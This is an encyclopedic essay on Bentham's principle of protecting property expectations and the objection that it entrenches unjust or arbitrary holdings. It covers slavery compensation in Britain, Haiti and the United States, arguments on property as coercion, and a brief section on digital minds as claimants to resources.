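# The objection that protecting property expectations entrenches unjust or arbitrary holdings

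## Security of expectations and the objection to it

Security of expectations is the principle that the law should let people rely on keeping what they now hold, because they plan their lives around keeping it. Unlike defences of property based on labour, merit or natural right, it depends only on owners' expectation of keeping their holdings, not on how they acquired them. Socialists, egalitarians and advocates of redress for past wrongs have replied with the entrenchment objection, which holds that such a principle protects any existing distribution, just or unjust, against correction.

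Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English jurist who systematized utilitarianism, gave the best-known statement of the principle. Utilitarians judge laws by their effect on happiness, and in *Principles of the Civil Code* Bentham asked what property law contributes to it. The English text comes from the 1843 edition of his works. Its editor, John Bowring, drew partly on Bentham's manuscripts and partly on the French version that Étienne Dumont, a Genevan exile, had published in 1802, so the exact wording may not always be Bentham's.

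### Four aims and the place of expectation

Bentham gives the legislator one overall purpose, the happiness of the political community, and four subordinate aims. Subsistence is having enough to live on. Abundance is wealth beyond that. Equality concerns how evenly people share wealth. Security is protection against injury to one's person, honour, property or legal condition, and Bentham treats liberty as a branch of it. He admits that the four overlap.

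Equality matters in this scheme. Bentham sees no reason for the law to try to give one person more than another, since the favoured person's gain would be someone else's loss. When the aims conflict, though, he puts subsistence and security first, comparing them to life itself and abundance and equality to its ornaments. Of the first two, the legislator should attend mostly to security, because cultivators who can count on keeping their crops will feed themselves without being ordered to. Security is also the only aim that necessarily involves the future, because being secure means being safe over a period of time, whereas people can be fed or equal at a single moment.

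Bentham uses "expectation" to mean the human disposition to look forward and to feel pleasure and pain in advance. It allows people to form a general plan of conduct, and he describes it as a chain that links a person's present to their future and to the generations after them. A farmer who drains a field this year is counting on harvests ten years away, and perhaps on a child's harvests after that. Whoever takes the field inflicts a material loss and a separate evil, which Bentham calls the "pain of disappointed expectation". Before there were laws, people had only a feeble hope of keeping what they had gathered. Law made possession durable enough to plan around, and under the principle of security, events should match the expectations that the laws have produced, so far as those events depend on law.

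### Why equality gives way

In his *Pannomial Fragments*, Bentham assumes that each added pound brings less happiness than the one before, an assumption economists now call diminishing marginal utility. He doubts that ten thousand times the wealth brings even twice the happiness. Moving £1 a year from someone with £100,000 to someone with £10 therefore raises total happiness. Moving it from someone with £100,000 to someone with £99,999 lowers the total, because between near-equals the loser loses more happiness than the gainer gains. Bentham accepts that if only these immediate effects mattered, the makers of a new constitution would have sufficient reason to take from the richest until fortunes were equal or very nearly so.

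Two further effects, fear and discouragement, reverse the result. Bentham lists four evils that follow from an attack on property: going without the thing, the pain of losing it, the fear of losing what remains, and the destruction of the will and the means to work. The first two stay with the victim, but the last two spread because other owners hear of the taking and wonder about their own position. After one act of violence, a few timid people lose heart. After several, prudent people cut back their enterprises and eventually leave or stop trying.

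One can write the reckoning as a rough sum:

ΔH = G − L − D − A − W

Here ΔH is the change in total happiness, G the recipient's gain, L the loser's material loss, D the loser's disappointment, A the alarm among all other owners, and W the later loss of production. When the recipient is much poorer than the loser, G exceeds L. But A and W grow with the number of owners who become alarmed, and Bentham believes they would far outweigh the other terms under a known policy of full levelling. The result is much less certain for a small or predictable transfer. None of the terms depends on how the loser acquired the property.

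### The argument of chapter 11

In Chapter 11, Bentham extends this reasoning to existing distributions of property, whatever they are. The legislator, he writes, "ought to maintain the distribution which is actually established". He calls this a simple rule that suits every state and applies it to four countries. In America the cultivator owns the land. In England he is a farmer, which then meant a tenant. In Hungary he is attached to the soil, and in Russia "he is a slave". Bentham's description of America omits the enslaved people who worked the plantations of the southern states. He concedes that these arrangements do not produce equal happiness, but concludes that the supreme principle of security "directs the preservation of all these distributions".

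Bentham's own Russian example is about as difficult for his position as any a critic could have chosen. The lord's holdings include the cultivator himself, and although Bentham favoured gradual emancipation, chapter 11 makes no exception for the cultivator.

Bentham argues that any different distribution has to take something from somebody, and that taking from one owner makes all owners less secure, because of the alarm just described. The new distribution would not last either, since people would change their shares within a day by working, saving, spending and trading. If the original shares justified a correction, so would the new ones, and owners could never relax. Keeping everyone equal would require what Bentham calls an army of inquisitors and executioners, to take from those who had added to their shares and give to those who had squandered theirs. It would then make sense to squander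 one's share rather than work to increase it.

Bentham thinks a country can recover from a conquest or revolution that overturns property, because the shock passes and industry revives. But he thinks it could not recover if property were overthrown for the sake of equality, because the reason for taking it would remain.

In an appendix on what he calls the levelling system, Bentham estimates that an equal division of England's wealth would give each person little more than £20 a year, equivalent to a capital of £600. Anything that cannot exist in portions of that size, such as large workshops, complete libraries and laboratories, would have to be given up. He imagines a moderate egalitarian protesting that the aim is only to trim excessive fortunes and relieve misery, and answers that the principle gives no point at which to stop.

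The argument from constant correction works against someone who wants to maintain a particular distribution of holdings, but it has little force against a court that returns a stolen field, since the court's work is over once the owner has the field back. The claim that there is no stopping place is weaker still, because a legislator who aims to relieve poverty can stop when the poor have enough, as Bentham himself proposes elsewhere in the same work.

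### How much correction Bentham allowed

Bentham distinguishes an attack on security, which is an unforeseen shock that follows no fixed rule, from a deduction, which is regular, necessary and expected, like a settled tax. A deduction costs the payer money without alarming anyone. Taking the same sum can be either, depending on how the state collects it. His list of permissible deductions includes fines on offenders to compensate the people they injured, so the principle does not protect a living thief.

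Bentham goes further on poverty, arguing that a person who lacks necessities has a stronger title than the owner of a surplus, because death is a greater evil than a rich person's disappointment at losing a limited part of that surplus. He would have the contribution to the poor cover only simple necessities, because he fears that anything more would punish hard work.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), Bentham later restated his view as the "disappointment-prevention principle", which still allowed taxation to fund vital services and expropriation in war or famine, usually with compensation. In a manuscript of 1822, he wanted the means of happiness shared as equally as universal security permits. Kelly (1990), in a book on Bentham's theory of justice, reads him as a moderate welfare-state liberal with egalitarian leanings.

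Bentham did not oppose every redistribution, so the entrenchment objection has to be narrower. The exceptions he allows cover present need, public necessity and offenders who can still pay. They offer little to people whose complaint concerns a wrong that the law authorised, or one committed by people who died long ago.

### Four charges

The objection combines four charges, and a good reply to one may leave the others standing.

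The simplest form of the objection is that the principle ignores how a holding arose. The owner of a stolen estate may rely on it as much as the owner of an estate built up by honest work, and would be as disappointed to lose it. Bentham quotes apologists for confiscation who said that most large fortunes "have been founded in injustice", and he answers that they presume a crime where they ought to prove one. He compares stripping all great proprietors because some ancestor may have acquired wealth wrongly to bombarding a city on the suspicion that it contains some thieves. This is a strong argument against wholesale confiscation, but it does not help an owner whose title someone has traced to a particular fraud.

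Critics also object that the argument is circular. The law assigns a person a field, the person comes to count on keeping it, and this reliance then becomes the reason the law must not take it away. Any law that lasted long enough, including the law of serfdom, would then justify itself. Bentham strengthens the objection when he observes that a legislator could shape the expectations of a new people who had none yet, as a sculptor shapes marble, and that a reformer can avoid disappointing anyone by setting a law to take effect at a distant date. On this view, expectations are a reason to give notice and delay reform, but it is less clear whether they are also a reason to keep the existing distribution.

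A further objection is that Bentham's argument centres on the pain of losing what one expected to keep, which only owners can suffer, and large owners have the most to lose. Bentham does count the landless, under the evil of non-possession, but he rates that evil as merely negative. In the same chapter he praises William Penn's settlers in North America as men of peace and describes the peoples of the interior as "barbarous hordes" without fixed homes. He does not consider what those peoples expected of the land. His partial answer is that the poor draw their subsistence from the wealth of the rich and so suffer when the rich take fright. *Happiness, Well-Being, and William Thompson’s Social(ist) Utilitarianism* (Kaswan, 2008) recounts how Thompson, an Irish follower of Bentham, accepted the same four aims but took them in a very different direction.

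The last objection is that the principle entrenches past wrongs. Bentham condemned the Romans for founding colonies by dispossessing the legitimate proprietors of conquered countries. Security of expectations favours those proprietors at the time of the conquest, but a century later it favours the colonists' descendants, who took nothing themselves and have built, borrowed and married in reliance on owning the land. Because heirs expect to inherit, each generation adds to the reliance on the holding, while the victims' descendants gradually stop expecting anything. If the land is held long enough, the principle therefore protects a holding that was acquired by violating it.

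### Unjust and arbitrary holdings

An unjust holding is one that traces back to a wrong, such as theft, conquest, enslavement or fraud, or to an unjust law. An arbitrary holding is one that came about through luck, such as birth, inheritance or location, without anyone being wronged. Neither term implies that the present owner did anything wrong. A blameless woman who inherits a stolen estate has an unjust holding. A neighbour who inherits honestly bought land and finds oil under it has an arbitrary one.

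The objection that protecting expectations carries a past wrong forward applies only to unjust holdings. The objection that the propertyless are not counted requires no past wrong, and someone born with nothing into a society where others inherit could naturally make it. The objections about origins and circularity apply to both unjust and arbitrary holdings, but the critic seeks a different remedy for each. The victim of the theft, or the victim's heir, may have a better title to the stolen estate, so the remedy is rectification, meaning return or compensation. Nobody has a better title to the oil, so the critic must argue that luck is a poor reason for one person to have so much more than another, and the remedy is some form of redistribution.

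Bentham's replies also apply differently to arbitrary and unjust holdings. The argument from constant correction is a problem for critics of arbitrary holdings, because luck produces new inequalities as fast as a legislator can remove old ones. The demand for proof is a problem for critics of unjust holdings, who must show who took what from whom, often several generations back. But it is poorly suited to unjust laws, because a Russian lord who legally held serfs had committed no crime for a court to establish. The alarm argument applies to both kinds of holding, and its strength in each case depends on the factual question of whether other owners who see a correction have reason to think they are next.

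### Digital minds as claimants

A digital mind is a computer-based mind with moral status, meaning that its interests count for its own sake. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term super-beneficiary for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. They suppose, for example, that the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. The commentary *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out an ambiguity here, since the definition concerns a single being but one of their arguments rests on how many digital minds there could be.

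If such digital minds come to exist, the calculation that supports moving a pound from rich to poor would also support moving resources from humans to them, possibly on a vast scale. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that preserving human property rights could be defensible as a practical compromise. The entrenchment objection applies directly to that proposal, since it would protect unjust and arbitrary human holdings, while the digital minds might own nothing and so have no property expectations to protect. Bentham thought it absurd to torment the living for the sake of people who may never be born, which supports present owners as long as digital minds are only a prospect. But he based moral concern for animals on whether they can suffer, and the same test would extend that concern to digital minds that can suffer.

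## Slavery as the hardest case for protecting expectations

Slave owners legally bought, inherited and bequeathed human beings, and they made plans that depended on keeping them, as landowners did with land. Bentham's rule of preserving existing distributions covered slave owners too, yet he thought slavery indefensible and used most of his chapter on it in the *Civil Code* to argue for ending it.

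### Bentham's case against slavery

Bentham defines slavery by its duration. Under his definition, a slave is anyone who must spend their whole life serving a particular master, or whoever takes over that master's title, however mild the service. Bentham chose this test partly because a power that never ends is hard to limit. A master can raise his demands little by little, or look for excuses to torment a slave who refused him, and a slave who complains to a court must afterwards go home to the same master. Bentham therefore expected laws on the treatment of slaves to restrain only the most flagrant abuses.

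Some of slavery's defenders compared the slave's life to a schoolboy's and supposed that it might be happy. Bentham answers that no free person wants to become a slave, that every slave wants to be free, and that it is absurd to prove by calculation that people are happy when they find themselves miserable. He then concedes that the good and the evil might be nearly equal if each master had only one slave, which is odd given his argument that nobody would choose slavery. But because masters own hundreds or thousands of slaves, he argues, one person gains while many lose.

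Bentham's economic argument is that slaves produce less than free workers because extra effort brings them no reward and they have no security in what they earn. A slave who works harder only raises the master's idea of a normal day's work. One who saves attracts extortion from the master or his agents, so slaves hide their money or spend it at once, and for most of them there is "no to-morrow". Slavery thus deprives people of the ability to plan, and preserving that ability was Bentham's main reason for protecting property.

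He concludes that freed slaves would together produce more than their master lost. In the rough sum ΔH = G − L − D − A − W, the gain to the people freed (G) is then very large, and the loss of production (W) becomes a gain. Only the owners' loss (L) and disappointment (D), and the alarm of other owners (A), still count against abolition.

### Emancipation without disappointed owners

Bentham rejected sudden emancipation because of those remaining costs. He warned that a violent change would displease everybody, destroy all property and put people in situations for which they were not fitted. He wanted emancipation to benefit the master as far as possible.

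Bentham first considers letting slaves buy their freedom at a price fixed by law, but sees that masters would then keep them too poor to pay it. If the two sides bargain instead, he thinks, the slave will work hard to offer a large sum, and the master will let the slave grow rich so as to collect it. But the master can raise the price as the savings grow. Slaves would also have to reveal savings that, on Bentham's own account, they had good reason to hide.

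Bentham next proposes that slaves go free by right when their owner dies without an heir in the direct line. Distant relatives have only a weak hope of inheriting, and they would have none once they knew of the law, so he sees no injustice where "no expectation was disappointed".

He then suggests going further and freeing perhaps a tenth of the slaves at every change of ownership, even when a child inherits from a parent. He believes new heirs would hardly notice the difference, because they have no settled idea of the estate's value. Nephews who had already inherited from their own fathers could give up more. Bentham would choose the tenth by lot, to avoid intrigue over who deserved freedom, and would free whole families together. He also notes that slaves who feared losing their place in the draw would have another reason to stay obedient.

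Leaving births and the other measures aside, the share of slaves still in slavery after n successions is 0.9 to the power n:

- after four successions, 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66
- after six, 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53
- after seven, 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

It therefore takes seven successions for the share still enslaved to fall below half. If an estate changed hands every 25 years, that would take 175 years. A law passed in 1802, when Dumont's French edition appeared, would have freed half the slaves by about 1977. Someone who lived through two successions would have had a 19 per cent chance of being freed. Births make the result worse if the children of slaves are slaves too. An enslaved population that grew by just over 11 per cent between successions would not shrink.

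The lot is slow because Bentham gives heavy weight to heirs' expectations. Elsewhere in the *Civil Code* he calls death the natural moment for reform, since property then passes to people whose expectations are not yet formed. A law announced well in advance could have freed every slave at the owner's death and ended slavery in roughly a generation. Bentham proposed freeing them all only where the owner had no direct heir, because children count on inheriting.

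### Bentham's critics and Rosen's defence

Scholars including Douglas Long and Lea Campos Boralevi have criticised Bentham on slavery. In *Bentham and the oppressed* (1984), Campos Boralevi set out to test whether his practical proposals for oppressed groups were consistent with his theory, and to find the limits of his sympathy for them. Skelton's review of the 2005 essay collection *Utilitarianism and Empire*, published under the same title, summarises the critics' charge that Bentham was wrong to balance the security of slave owners' property against equality. They cite his preference for gradual emancipation as evidence.

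Fred Rosen replies in the same collection, drawing on a little-known letter that Bentham published in the *Public Advertiser* on 6 June 1789. Slave traders wanted compensation if Parliament closed their trade, and Bentham opposed paying them anything. In a passage that a commenter on the blog Butterflies and Wheels copied from an article about the letter, Bentham compares the traders to receivers of stolen goods and asks, "Is it worse to steal handkerchiefs and snuff-boxes than to steal men?" He also asks whether there were no innocent trades they could have put their time and money into.

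Rosen argues that Bentham favored gradual emancipation to protect the slaves. Without a new economic system to give them subsistence and security, freed people might end up worse off in relation to their former masters. Skelton finds this persuasive as history, since many opponents of slavery at the time held similar views, but complains that Rosen does not explain how Bentham's possible appeals to liberty or human rights would fit with his utilitarianism.

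Rosen's evidence on the slave trade is good, but his explanation of the gradual scheme fits Bentham's text less well. When Bentham discusses reconciling equality with security, he asks reformers to pay the same attention to property rights in ending slavery as in correcting other inequalities, and he ranks equality below security. He adds that people freed by degrees will be fitter to enjoy their freedom, which supports Rosen. But under his proposals, when a person is freed depends largely on when an owner dies and who inherits, and hardly at all on whether the freed person will have land or work. Bentham also reassures landowners that they will keep a "natural power over those who live by their labour".

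The 1789 letter also creates a difficulty for the scheme. If slave traders resemble receivers of stolen goods, so do the planters who bought from them. Bentham could answer that a trader loses only future business, while a planter loses something he already holds and may have inherited. That distinction follows from security of expectations, but critics object that it should carry no weight when the thing held is a person.

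### The British settlement of 1833

The British Parliament's Act of 28 August 1833 emancipated more than 800,000 people and granted their owners £20 million. Anson and Bennett (2022), in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, describe this payment as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. The sum was about 40 per cent of government spending that year, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020). The Act assigned the money to those "at present entitled to the Services of the Slaves", and the freed people received nothing.

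Most of the formerly enslaved also had to go on working for their former masters. Under what Parliament called apprenticeship, they were to work without pay for up to six more years, although the system ended early, in 1838. Their unpaid labour was therefore part of the owners' compensation.

A Slave Compensation Commission in Whitehall assessed the claims. Under the Act, it divided the £20 million among the colonies according to the number of enslaved people registered in each and their average sale price over the eight years to the end of 1830. Barbados received about £1.73 million for 82,807 people, or £21 each, by Anson and Bennett's figures. Mauritius received about £2.11 million for 68,613, or £31 each, and the Cape of Good Hope £1.25 million for 38,427, or £32 each. The sale prices reflected what buyers would pay for another person's future labour. The scheme did not estimate what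 the enslaved had lost.

The government borrowed £15 million through a syndicate led by the financiers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and paid the other £5 million in government stock. According to a University College London submission to REF, the national assessment of university research, 46,000 slave owners received awards. Anson and Bennett traced £3.4 million of the stock and found that by 1844 the recipients had sold almost all of it for cash. Slave owners had exchanged their claims to own people for money, which they could invest or leave to their children without anyone questioning their title.

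The government redeemed the debt in 2015, but nobody knows how much of the 1833 borrowing taxpayers repaid then. Full Fact explains that the Treasury had merged the original loan into another bond in 1927, and by then investors had been able to choose between repayment and conversion. The Treasury has no record of how much of that borrowing was still outstanding.

### Haiti and the American South

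Haitians had to compensate their former slaveholders even though they had already freed themselves. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue overthrew slavery in a revolution, and Haiti declared independence in 1804. In 1825 France sent fourteen warships with 494 guns to deliver its terms for recognising the country. Cross (2024) recounts in *Dividends of the Colour Line* that these terms included trade preferences and an indemnity of 150 million francs for the former owners of slaves and plantations. Cross cites a *New York Times* estimate that the debt cost Haitians up to $115 billion, eight times the size of the country's economy in 2020.

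The indemnity covered land as well as people. The planters had lost possession more than twenty years earlier, but France still made Haitians pay for the planters' disappointed expectations. Haiti's King Henri Christophe had foreseen the demand. In 1819 he wrote to the English abolitionist Thomas Clarkson that free men who accepted such a condition would cover themselves with infamy.

Beauvois (2016), in *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition*, compares about thirty abolitions in the Americas between 1777 and 1888. Governments compensated owners with money, with forced labour by the people they freed and occasionally with land. They regarded the owners as the injured party, whereas present-day reparations claims are made for the enslaved and their descendants. Beauvois gives these figures for some of the main cases:

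| Abolition | Money paid to owners | Forced labour required by law |
|---|---|---|
| British colonies, 1834 | £20.0 million | 4–6 years (4 in practice) |
| Danish colonies, 1847 | £0.2 million | 12 years (1 in practice) |
| French colonies, 1848 | £5.0 million | None listed |
| District of Columbia, 1862 | £0.2 million | None listed |
| Surinam, 1863 | £1.0 million | 10 years |
| Southern United States, 1865 | None | None listed |
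| Puerto Rico, 1873 | £1.4 million | 3 years |

In the American South, slaveholders used their claim to compensation to oppose abolition. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", and slaveholders argued that this covered slaves. When Virginia's legislators debated abolition in early 1832, after Nat Turner's slave revolt, opponents of abolition estimated that compensating owners for the state's 400,000 slaves would cost more than $100 million. Cross argues that setting the price that high was a way to rule out abolition. By the 1860s the estimate for the whole country had passed $3 billion, more than the value of all other property in the South.

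Abraham Lincoln favoured compensation, and the federal government paid slaveholders in the District of Columbia in 1862. Late in the Civil War he failed to persuade his cabinet to offer southern slaveholders $400 million. The southern slaveholders lost the war and received nothing, and the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 extinguished their remaining claims. The money saved did not go to the people they had enslaved. Congress set aside no funds to buy land for the freed people, and the federal bureau responsible for their welfare eventually told many of them that the land they had hoped for was not theirs.

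### Did the planters have a title?

The owners' claim to compensation looked strongest if their original title was good, which abolitionists disputed. In his 1823 pamphlet *Thoughts on the Necessity of Improving the Condition of the Slaves*, Clarkson grants that the planters' interests deserve attention, but argues that anyone who considers the planters' wealth must weigh it against the liberty of 800,000 people. He argues that each person's liberty is their own property, and that the slaves lacked theirs only because others had taken it by force and still withheld it.

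To compare the two kinds of property, Clarkson imagines ruffians seizing an English gentleman on the banks of the Thames and carrying him, his wife and his daughters off to slavery in Algiers. The gentleman would give up everything he owned in England to escape, even if he had to beg for the rest of his life. Clarkson concludes that liberty is worth more than the planters' gold, but his premise supports a stronger conclusion. If the slaves' liberty was always their own, the planters held something stolen, and it is hard to see why their interest should count as a property claim.

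Other abolitionists drew the stronger conclusion. Ottobah Cugoano, who had been enslaved in Grenada, demanded in 1787 that slavery end at once without compensation to slaveholders. Elizabeth Heyrick, a British campaigner, wrote in 1824 that compensation was due first to the slave.

Slaveholders replied that the law had made their property in slaves as good as any other. In the Virginia debate, owners claimed a right to the children of enslaved women like an orchard owner's right to fruit. Lincoln's argument from shared responsibility was more serious. He thought it unfair to penalise slaveholders for something the law had permitted and the whole economy, including the North, had profited from. This is a reasonable case for dividing the cost of abolition among everyone who had gained from slavery. It does not show that anyone had a title to another person, and the slaves, who had gained nothing,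 would also have had a claim on the money raised.

Cross discusses a student's notes from Hegel's lectures of 1824–25, according to which a slave has no obligation to stay even where the law guarantees slavery. The notes leave it to the state to decide how to compensate a master who bought in good faith. On this view, a slave does not have to wait until the owner is paid to go free.

### Payment as the price of abolition

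Defenders of the British settlement can concede that the planters had no rightful title and still say that the money bought a peaceful end to slavery. A family that pays kidnappers may be doing the right thing, even though the kidnappers have no right to the money. Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist born into slavery, called the money that associates paid for his legal freedom in 1846 a ransom for something that was self-evidently his.

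The price of getting slave owners to accept emancipation is easily confused with money they were owed. John Stuart Mill listed slave emancipation among the reforms that "require compensation to individual interests", in a passage quoted in Liberty Matters' *Mill on Reform and Compensation* (2015). "Require" could mean that owners would otherwise block the reform or that the public owed them the money. A British Treasury tweet quoted by the historians Shepherd and Reid was ambiguous in the same way, describing the £20 million as money used "to buy freedom for all slaves in the Empire".

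The price argument is plausible as a factual claim about Britain, but hard to prove. Compensation probably made abolition easier to pass, but UCL's *Legacies of British Slave-ownership* (2013) also credits a huge popular campaign, commercial doubts about slavery's future and the resistance of the enslaved, which culminated in the Jamaican rebellion of Christmas 1831. Nobody can say whether Parliament would have acted in 1833 without compensation or, if not, how much longer people would have stayed in slavery.

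The argument applies poorly to other countries. Haiti's indemnity freed no one, because the revolution had already ended slavery there. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, and Beauvois lists no payment to owners there, although Brazilian law had earlier kept children born to enslaved mothers working until the age of 21. In the United States, the expectation of compensation gave slaveholders a reason to call abolition unaffordable.

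Compensating one group of slaveholders could also raise the amount the next group demanded. In 1822 an arbitrator awarded American owners compensation for slaves whom British forces had carried off in the War of 1812, and Britain eventually paid $1,204,960 for 3,601 people. Cross reports that British slaveholders then used the valuations from that settlement as a benchmark when they asked for £64 million.

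How much owners should have received also depends on whether compensation was an entitlement or only the price of abolition. If they were entitled to it, they should have received the full value of what they lost, and the American owners who got nothing in 1865 were wronged. If it was only a price, the government should have paid no more than it took to secure abolition, and the American owners had no valid complaint. Neither reading justifies taking part of the payment from the enslaved through apprenticeship. The planters' political power may explain why Parliament accepted this arrangement.

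For the same reason, the price argument gives little support to protecting expectations. It justifies paying owners because they can obstruct a reform, so it would give nothing to a powerless owner who had relied on the law just as heavily. Bentham's concern about alarm offers a better reason to pay, since owners of land and houses might have feared for their own property if Parliament had abolished a legal form of property without compensation. But a law that ends property in human beings gives them little reason to expect that they will lose their land or houses.

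## Can the law justify holdings by the expectations it created?

Bentham defended existing holdings by pointing to their owners' expectations, but he also believed that the law had created those expectations. In *The Normative Resilience of Property* (1998), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron quotes a tax proposal in which Bentham says that hardship depends on disappointment, disappointment on expectation, and expectation on what people know of the law.

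Critics use the same chain against him. If the law had been different, people would have expected something different and relied on it just as much, so owners' expectations cannot show that the present law is better than the alternative. The argument is sound, but it concerns only which law is better. People who have lived under one law for a century may still have good reason to keep it, if changing it would do them more harm than good.

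### Expectations that do not come from law

Bentham thinks that some expectations arise without law. He imagines someone finding a diamond in the ground. The finder at once thinks of it as his own because he holds it, nobody knew of it before him, and he could hide it. A law that gave the diamond to someone else would not stop him hoping to keep it, so enforcing that law would disappoint him. But a discoverer cannot hide a mine or a new island as he could a diamond, so a law known in advance could keep him from ever thinking of it as his.

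The charge of circularity is therefore weaker for some possessions than for others. People would probably expect to keep the coats they wear and the houses they live in under almost any law, but they expect to keep company shares and patents, or to inherit a second cousin's fortune, only because of detailed rules that legislators and courts have made.

Bentham also thought that a settled law could be unjustified. He mentions a Turkish law under which the Sultan took the whole fortune of any official who died, leaving the children destitute. If the law was well known, the children should have expected to inherit nothing. Bentham condemns it anyway, because it contradicts the general rule that property passes to the nearest relatives.

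Bentham reasoned about inheritance taxes much as he did about emancipation. He preferred that the state take all of certain inheritances, before relatives came to expect them, rather than tax a share of what heirs already regarded as theirs. He compared the heirs to a hungry child, who enjoys a small cake more than a larger one it must partly give back. Waldron points out that Bentham's support for such reforms separates him from conservatives who oppose disruption as such.

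Bentham judged laws by happiness and counted disappointment as one pain among others, so his reasoning is not strictly circular. But this gives expectations a smaller role than his chapter 11 suggests. Disappointing them is a harm of changing the law, and a legislator who could avoid that harm would have to choose between laws on other grounds.

### Property as power over other people

Laws that give owners secure expectations also impose duties on everyone else. In *On The Jewish Question* (1844), Karl Marx examined the French declaration of rights of 1793, which listed equality, liberty, security and property. The declaration defined security as society's protection of each member's person, rights and property. Marx called this "the concept of police" and "the insurance of egoism". The right of property let owners use their goods as they pleased, without regard to anyone else, and the right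 to security guaranteed that they could continue to do so.

Marx also noticed that many American states had stopped requiring voters to own property. These states had declared wealth irrelevant to citizenship but left rich and poor as they were. He concluded that such a state still takes private property for granted.

Marx's attack on security is too sweeping, since the declaration protected persons as well as goods, and people who own nothing also need protection from assault. He mentions that the revolutionary government opened private letters while proclaiming security a right, which is a good reason to want the right enforced. He is more persuasive about existing holdings, because a guarantee that people will keep what they have gives no reason to think they should have it.

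The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale explained how such a guarantee affects people without property in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), a review of a textbook by Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver thought that a government protecting property merely prevented force against owners. Hale replied that it also stops people who use no force. Someone who quietly eats another person's peanuts breaks the law, and a buyer who pays five cents for them is paying for the owner's permission.

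Hale then considers a worker who owns nothing. No law forbids eating, but property law forbids the worker to eat any existing food, because somebody owns it. The worker also can't grow food or make goods to sell without using land or machinery that somebody else owns. Owners will usually lift these prohibitions only in return for work or money, so Hale concludes that property law coerces people into wage labour. Workers have some power too, because they can refuse to do work that employers need. Hale therefore treats wages as the result of pressure on both sides.

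In *Property and Sovereignty*, the philosopher Morris Cohen (1927) compared an owner's power with a government's. Roman lawyers distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a ruler's power over people. Cohen argued that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings", since an owner can exclude others from what they need until they do what he wants. He added that property law settles who will receive goods that do not exist yet. For example, a court that allows a gas company a 6 per cent return on its investment protects what the company has and also assigns it a share of what other people will produce.

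The regulation of such companies provides a clear example of circular reasoning. Suppose that a court promises the company 6 per cent of the market value of its works. That value depends on the profit buyers expect. If regulators allow prices that bring in $60,000 a year, buyers who want 6 per cent will pay $1 million for the works. If regulators allow only $30,000, the same buyers will pay $500,000. The company earns 6 per cent either way, so the rule cannot help the court decide which prices are fair. The US Supreme Court recognised this in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), when it held that rates could not depend on a value that itself depended on the expected rates. Regulators can avoid the circularity by using the amount that investors put in, which stays the same whatever rate they allow.

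Neither Hale nor Cohen thought these arguments condemned private property. Hale insisted that an act could be coercive and still be justified, and Cohen allowed that civilised life might need economic compulsion. Some readers now go further. According to *Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay by a libertarian, progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives both quote Hale to indict capitalism. But any system of property, including public ownership, has to keep some people from using some things. The relation between owners and the state also varies, according to *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, because people who favour strong property rights want the state's help against strangers but want its powers limited among neighbours. Hale's argument still undermines the assumption that only a change to the existing distribution would be coercive.

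### The existing distribution as a baseline

American judges once built that assumption into constitutional law. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a state law limiting bakery workers to 60 hours a week because it interfered with freedom of contract. The constitutional lawyer Cass Sunstein argues in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that the judges treated the distribution produced by existing property and contract law as natural. They therefore saw a limit on hours as government interference, but did not see the enforcement of property law that way. If the law had helped to put employers in the stronger position, the government was also making a choice when it left them there.

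The Court changed course in 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage for women in Washington State. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the community had to support workers whose wages were too low to live on, and was in effect subsidising their employers. Sunstein reads this decision as rejecting the old baseline, the distribution against which judges measure gains and losses. His argument shows that the old baseline was not neutral, but critics of existing holdings still need a theory of justice to decide what should replace it.

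Judges also choose which expectations to protect. According to John Brigham's *The Bias of Constitutional Property* (1987), American courts justify property rights by saying that settled or legitimate expectations deserve protection. But they have protected expectations about land much more fully than expectations about welfare benefits. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that a man deported for having belonged to the Communist Party had no accrued property right in his Social Security benefits. The Court did not treat welfare benefits as a form of property until *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). People can rely on a pension as heavily as on a field, so the judges must have been using some test besides reliance. For the same reason, legislators could not defend a law barring AI systems from owning property by pointing out that AI systems don't expect to own any.

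### One taxpayer under two codes

Income tax raises the same problem. Suppose Anna, an electrician, earns £50,000 before tax. Under code A she pays 20 per cent and keeps £40,000. Under code B she pays 35 per cent and keeps £32,500, and the extra £7,500 funds an allowance for her disabled neighbour.

Under code A, Anna buys a house with a mortgage she could not afford on £32,500. If Parliament then adopts code B, she may have to sell it, which counts heavily against the change under the principle of security. Under code B, she would have rented a smaller place and planned around that. Her neighbour would have moved into an adapted flat, relying on the allowance, and would lose it if Parliament adopted code A. Security of expectations therefore supports keeping whichever code is already in force, but it does not help Parliament decide which one to adopt in the first place.

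The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel draw a stronger conclusion in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). Many taxpayers think of their pre-tax income as their own and of taxation as the government taking part of it. Murphy and Nagel call this attitude everyday libertarianism and argue that it wrongly treats property rights as existing before taxation. Anna could not earn £50,000 without courts, a currency and other institutions that depend on taxes. Her property rights come from the whole legal system, including its tax law, so she cannot use her pre-tax income as a neutral standard for judging the tax. Murphy and Nagel conclude that she is entitled to whatever a just system would leave her with.

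The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Redistribution* (2004) makes a related point about tax collection. Employers withhold some taxes from pay, while governments collect others after the taxpayer has received the money. Only the second method takes money the taxpayer already has, but it would be strange if that made an otherwise identical tax unjust. Under either method, the taxpayer's lasting legal claim is to the net amount.

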